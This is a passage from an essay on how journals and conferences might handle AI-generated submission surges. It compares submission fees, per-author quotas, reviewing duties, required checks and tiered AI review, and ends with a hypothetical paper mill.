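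By contrast, the curl project keeps the discussion of a minor vulnerability beside the report. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg invites anyone to comment and says the maintainers will reconsider a verdict if an objection is convincing. The team also explains why it rejects a report, according to curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Journals could keep a similar public list of objections and replies for each paper without waiting to decide on a retraction. PubPeer already publishes such objections, but editors have no duty to answer them.

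AI companies publish reports on the risks of their own models without sending them to referees, though outsiders sometimes review them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the risk report Anthropic released in August 2026 and said in November that the report understated how much AI research at the company had accelerated. The time between the release and METR's criticism was about as long as a typical biomedical journal takes to accept a paper, but readers had the uncorrected report in the meantime.

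Such a review can go deeper than refereeing. For a separate assessment that November, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, whereas journal referees seldom see even the raw data behind a paper. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see, and METR needs the company's permission to see it. De Millo and Lipton object to companies that use hand-picked referees, who know where a proof came from and which verdict is expected. However, METR's criticism of the August report shows that a reviewer with privileged access can still reach an unwelcome conclusion.

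### When waiting does harm

The communities differ most in what happens while a claim waits:

| Community | Who checks, and how fast | Cost of accepting a wrong claim | Cost of delaying a sound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | Editors and referees, in weeks to months | Others cite it or build on it, often for years | Authors lose time; outsiders lack a reason to trust it |
| curl | Maintainers, in hours to about two weeks | Wasted work, or a patch that makes users less safe | Users remain exposed to attack |
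| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors, after publication | Readers are misled until someone removes it | Usually small, since the sources are already public |
| Stack Overflow | Moderators and readers, after publication | Code fails or contains a hidden flaw | A programmer waits for help |
| LessWrong | Moderators for newcomers, then readers | Researchers build on weak work | Findings about current AI go out of date |
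| AI companies' risk reports | The company, then sometimes outsiders over months | People trust a system that is less safe than they think | People use the system before anyone has checked the report |

Academia has an advantage with new claims that nobody can test quickly. A programmer can run a suspect piece of code and a Wikipedia editor can look up a source, but a new theory of ageing may take years to test. Doctors and governments have good reason to want experts to judge whether such a claim deserves belief, even though referees make many mistakes. It also helps that papers have named authors with long careers. But neither advantage requires a paper to sit unread for months, and other communities correct obvious errors much faster than journals do.

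It is unfair to compare a journal with a software project on speed alone, because a software vulnerability is dangerous whether or not anyone believes the report. A false theorem does no damage until someone relies on it, and a true one will usually still be true when the review ends. Some research is more like a vulnerability report, though. If a study finds that a common drug causes heart attacks, patients keep taking the drug during the review, and a preprint helps only if their doctors act on it.

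Editors could copy the curl project, which sorts vulnerability reports by severity before investigating them fully. They would have to guard against exaggeration, since people who report vulnerabilities almost never understate them and authors have similar reasons to call their results urgent. But a quick check of how much a paper would matter if true would let an editor find referees for a drug study today and leave a minor theorem until next month.

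## Fees, quotas and required checks in place of delay

A journal that responds to important papers within days loses the deterrent of a long wait, but it could charge money instead. On Azar's figures, a top economics journal that cut its first response time from four months to a day would have to raise its fee by about $640 to discourage submissions unlikely to be accepted as much as before. Without the increase, authors would find it worth submitting papers with a chance of acceptance four percentage points lower, and four percent of an acceptance worth $16,000 is $640.

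### Submission fees

Most journals charge far less than that or nothing. In a July 2026 census of 500 economics journals, Fourie found that 113 charged for submission, with a median fee of $143. Of the 50 highest-ranked journals, 34 charged a fee, compared with one of the 50 lowest-ranked.

Fees have an advantage over delay when authors can generate papers in bulk. Someone who submits ten papers a month waits for all of them at once but pays a fee for each, which at $143 per paper comes to $17,160 a year. But a fee at one journal may only send the paper to a cheaper one. In Fourie's model, referees as a group save work only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that use fewer reports. Journals' records from before and after a fee change could show how often that happens.

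Whether a fee deters weak submissions also depends on when it is charged. Many open-access journals charge authors only after accepting a paper. This hardly discourages authors from submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted, because they pay nothing if the paper is rejected.

Achim shows how a fee could also restore the screening that is lost when AI makes papers easier to produce. Suppose close review of an ambitious paper is worth 8 to a strong researcher and 3 to a weak one, and preparing the paper costs either of them 4. The weak researcher doesn't submit. If AI cuts the cost to 1, the weak researcher gains by imitating the strong one, but any fee between 2 and 7 deters the weak researcher while the strong one still submits.

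A single entry fee works in this example because the editor wants no papers from weak researchers. If the editor also wants to review their more modest papers, the fee has to rise with a paper's scope. A flat fee costs the same for an ambitious paper as for a modest one, so it gives a weak researcher no reason to choose the modest one. This result comes from a model with two kinds of researcher, who differ in quality but not in wealth. A journal would also need a measure of scope that authors could not dispute or manipulate.

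Other models give different results for fees. Achim cites one by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi in which well-chosen fees prevent the welfare losses from a surge of AI-driven submissions. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models a system in which experts review only some papers and a cheaper screen handles the rest. Under some conditions, the authors willing to pay most for expert review are those least sure of their work, because their papers are most likely to fail the screen. A journal that sold places in the expert queue might therefore fill it with weaker papers. According to the economist Joshua Gans's summary of his argument, Scott Cunningham expects journals to raise fees anyway because they will struggle to tell good papers from bad.

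### Who can afford to submit

A $143 fee is negligible for a well-funded laboratory, but a researcher without a grant may have to pay it personally. Fourie cites a study of accounting and finance by Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan, which found that submission fees narrow the choice of journals for authors with fewer resources. In *Peer Review 2027*, Munger supports trying fees and thinks journals can reduce this inequality.

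The usual remedy is a waiver. In Fourie's census, 88 journals offered one to authors in low-income countries and 18 had a student rate. Waivers are practical, but a rule based on country misses poorly funded researchers in rich countries. A refund doesn't help someone who can't pay the fee upfront. It is also unclear how waivers affect the quality of submissions, because nobody knows the quality of the papers that fees currently keep out.

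The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) tried to charge mainly the heaviest submitters. For its 2026 conference, it set a fee of $100 per paper but waived it if none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission, according to IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025). A student with one paper still has to pay if a supervisor co-wrote another submission, while a paper mill that puts a different customer's name on each manuscript pays nothing.

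IJCAI reserved the proceeds for its referees. IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* sets out three tiers, the highest of which requires referees to finish every stage on time and take on extra papers. The reward is a discount on the conference's registration fee, so referees who do not attend gain nothing from it.

### Limits on papers per author

A quota makes authors choose which papers to submit. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, shows that cheap production can then improve the average submission. Suppose a manuscript's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If an author has *M* manuscripts and submits the best *K*, their average value is

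1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1)).

With a limit of two, the average is 0.50 for an author with two manuscripts, 0.70 for one with four and 0.93 for one with 20.

Authors only have to know which of their papers are better, and they seem more able to judge this than how good each one is. NeurIPS authors greatly overestimated their chances of acceptance, but Lawford cites a study at ICML in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than referees' scores did. However, someone who has not read the 20 AI-generated manuscripts cannot rank them.

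Lawford also compares quotas with fees that produce the same number of submissions. Suppose everyone has eight manuscripts and the journal can review two per author. If half the authors find any given fee twice as burdensome as the others do, a fee high enough to reduce submissions to that level stops the more burdened half from submitting at all. The other half submit four papers each, with an average value of 0.75. A quota of two lets everyone submit and raises the average to 0.83. If the fee burdened all authors equally, it would do better than the quota, because authors with unusually many good papers could submit more.

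Many venues already have quotas. The philosophy journal *Mind* has one of the strictest, and *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period?* (Leiter, 2026) quotes it. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) gives the limit at VLDB, a database conference, and Lawford gives the limit at *The Accounting Review*. JPART is the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*.

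| Venue | Limit per author |
|---|---|
| *Mind* | One article in any 12 months, for corresponding authors |
| JPART, from January 2027 | Three papers a year, or two if the editors desk-reject both |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first submissions in any 24 months |
| VLDB | 12 papers a year |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers |

JPART received 119 submissions in April 2026, up from 45 to 50 a month in autumn 2023 (JPART, 2026). It began its quota as a pilot in July with slightly looser limits and will review the results in June 2027. ICLR's limit will affect very few people, since ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to the previous conference. Lawford reports that *California Management Review* added a submission fee in September 2026 because its existing quota had not been enough.

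Quotas are hard to design for papers with several authors. If a venue counts only the person who submits, as arXiv does, co-authors can take turns. JPART prevents this by counting a paper against every listed author, but then a student's paper can be blocked because the supervisor has reached the limit. If a venue divides each paper equally among its authors, people have a reason to add names. Someone allowed two solo papers could submit ten by adding four names to each.

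Shah's solution uses a model of how readers assign credit, in which the lead author of a five-author paper gets about 44% of it. Ten such papers would earn that author as much credit as 4.4 solo papers. To remove this gain, Shah charges each author of a paper with *a* authors

*N₁* / *N∞* + (1 − *N₁* / *N∞*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*),

where *N₁* is the limit for someone who writes alone and *N∞* is the most papers anyone may submit. Each author has a budget of *N₁*. With limits of 2 and 20, a five-author paper costs each author 0.49, so a lead author can submit four of them and earn less credit than from two solo papers.

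The journal TMLR has used a generalised version of this rule since July 2026. Shah warns that if organisers set that version generously, padding author lists becomes worthwhile again. The argument also assumes that authors care about diluted credit, but a paper mill's customer may need only one publication, with any number of co-authors.

### Duties to review and payment for reviewing

Some conferences require authors to review papers in return for having their own reviewed. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the ACL's conferences, describes in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) how its system came under strain. Between the January and May cycles, submissions rose by 62%, but the number of reviewers rose by only 23% and the number of area chairs hardly changed.

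The organisers responded by assigning more reviews to authors with several papers and accepting less qualified reviewers, and admitted that quality might suffer. They could not reduce anyone's load because they had no volunteers to take over the work. Requiring authors to review cannot provide enough qualified reviewers if most of the additional papers come from people who aren't qualified to referee.

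At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no qualified referee among their authors. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. For 2027, it allows each author only one such paper. The organisers acknowledge that this gives qualified referees a reason to be listed as authors of papers they did not work on. Even referees who agree to review can have AI write their reviews, which takes them almost no time.

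Payment might attract more referees or make them faster. In 2014 Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor reported an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Shortening the deadline from six weeks to four brought reports in much sooner, and paying $100 for meeting the shorter deadline sped them up further. Neither change had much effect on the quality of reports or on referees' willingness to review. In a 2013 laboratory experiment by Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues, material rewards made reviewing worse. Journals can therefore gain some speed by shortening deadlines, which costs nothing, and some more by paying referees, but these experiments give no reason to expect better checking.

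Submission fees could cover such payments. If a journal charges $143, sends half its submissions to referees and gets three reports on each, it can pay about $95 per report. Authors whose papers are not sent to referees would help pay for reviews of other papers. Only ten journals in Fourie's census reported paying referees in any form.

In Achim's model of a full market, where authors buy referees' time, cheaper papers always leave society better off overall. But this result assumes that a contract can specify the referees' work, and Achim notes that paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care.

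### Checks that every paper must pass

Waiting is meant to allow time for scrutiny as well as to deter authors. A journal could do some of that scrutiny without the wait by requiring papers to pass specific checks. Software can look up every reference on the day a paper arrives, although authors need a way to contest false alarms. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* quotes the economist Luis Garicano, who expects authors to run such tools before submitting, after which "the AI referee will find nothing new." If authors did this, most false references would disappear from the literature, but passing the check would no longer show that an author had been careful.

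Rules on sharing data and code have a better record, since the Institute for Replication could reproduce most papers from journals that had them. The rules are a heavier burden for researchers with confidential records or data that took years to collect than for someone who downloads a public health survey or invents a dataset, who can comply with almost no effort.

Ma would also require authors to supply a "blueprint," a map linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Once an author had drawn the map, any reader could check a single link without reconstructing the whole argument. Ma has built a prototype. AI could generate the map along with the paper, so the requirement wouldn't deter anyone, but referees might still use the map to find claims that lack evidence.

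Most leading journals require authors to disclose their use of AI, but few authors do. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, nearly always a disclosure rule. AI-written text increased just as quickly at those journals as at the others. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI use.

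The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. They searched only methods sections and acknowledgments, so they would have missed statements in cover letters. Some policies were also too new to have affected published papers. Still, the gap is too wide for editors to treat a missing disclosure as evidence that an author did not use AI. He and Bu suggest that authors fear harsher treatment if they admit using AI, which means the rule mainly burdens honest people. Editors also learn little about a paper's quality from a disclosure. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues for more attention to how authors evaluate a model's output.

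Journals can also review a study before it has any results. For a registered report, authors submit their question and planned analysis, and referees can improve the design before anyone spends money on the study. The journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues reported that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Authors may choose the format for riskier ideas, but the size of the gap suggests that the format also helps negative results get published.

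Referees must approve the plan before data collection starts, so the wait comes earlier, which is hard on a researcher with a short contract. The format also works poorly for existing data, because an author can run 100 analyses first and then submit a "plan" for the one that worked. With new data, an honest author still has to carry out every study that AI helped to plan.

### Separate tracks for different papers

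Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson of Texas A&M University propose reserving human referees for complex studies (*Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review*, Texas A&M Stories, 2026). AI would review cross-sectional surveys, which collect data at one point in time, and systematic reviews of earlier research. Journals would label these papers as AI-reviewed or publish them in a companion journal. Human reviewers would continue to handle experiments, studies that follow participants over time, and other demanding work. They would also check a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers, and journals would use any errors found to recalibrate the system.

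The proposal would save referees much work, but it is still untested. Most of the formulaic NHANES papers would go to the AI tier, and an AI reviewer reading them one at a time would probably pass many of them. Patterson replies that the present system is already full of such papers and that a separate tier would confine them. That would protect referees more than readers, because if people checked 100 of 1,000 AI-reviewed papers, they would learn roughly how many were wrong but leave most of the errors in print. Systematic reviews also seem a poor choice for the AI tier, because doctors use them to choose treatments.

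Patterson intends the AI tier to be less prestigious, so that universities will reward harder studies. This would work only if hiring committees considered which tier a paper was in. A committee that only counted publications would give authors even more reason to produce simple papers. Researchers may also reject the idea. *When disclosure rules are not enough* cites a survey in which more than 60% of respondents rejected having AI write an initial review report, though 57% accepted AI assisting a human referee.

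Other reforms separate publication from certification. Since 2023 the biology journal *eLife* has published every paper it sends to referees, together with their reports, without accepting or rejecting it. The author gets a public assessment and has less reason to try journal after journal, which saves referees from reviewing the same paper repeatedly. But editors still decide which papers to send out, so a surge in submissions adds to their work.

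ICLR makes rejected papers public under their authors' names. This gives researchers with a reputation to protect a reason not to submit weak work, without making anyone pay or wait. But the policy is not new, and submissions have kept growing rapidly.

### A paper mill with a thousand manuscripts

Suppose a paper mill has 1,000 AI-generated manuscripts and 100 customers, each willing to sign ten of them as the only author. These measures would affect it very differently:

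| Measure | What the mill can still do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Four-month wait | Submit all 1,000 at once | In use |
| Flat fee of $143 | Submit all 1,000 for $143,000 | In use |
| Fee tied to scope | Submit all 1,000, paying more for those that look ambitious | Model only |
| IJCAI's fee | Submit 100 free, or all 1,000 for $100,000 | Introduced for 2026 |
| Three papers per author a year | Submit up to 300 to each journal | Pilot at JPART |
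| One paper per author without a qualified referee | Submit 100, or more if a referee lends a name | Introduced for ICLR 2027 |
| Reference check | Correct the references and submit all 1,000 | Software exists |
| Required data and code | Submit all 1,000 with public or invented data | In use |
| Disclosure of AI use | Say nothing and submit all 1,000 | In use |
| Registered reports | Submit 1,000 plans and invent the results later | In use |

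If journals accepted 5% of the manuscripts, the flat fee would cost the mill $2,860 per accepted paper, which it could add to the price of authorship. A quota holds back more papers at any one journal, but the mill can send the rest elsewhere. Patterson points out that publishers cannot track submissions across thousands of journals. If journals could verify who the authors were, a quota shared by all journals would limit each customer to a few papers a year, but the mill could still recruit more customers. To stop the mill itself, a journal would have to ask for things harder to generate, such as original laboratory records or an author who can answer questions about the work.
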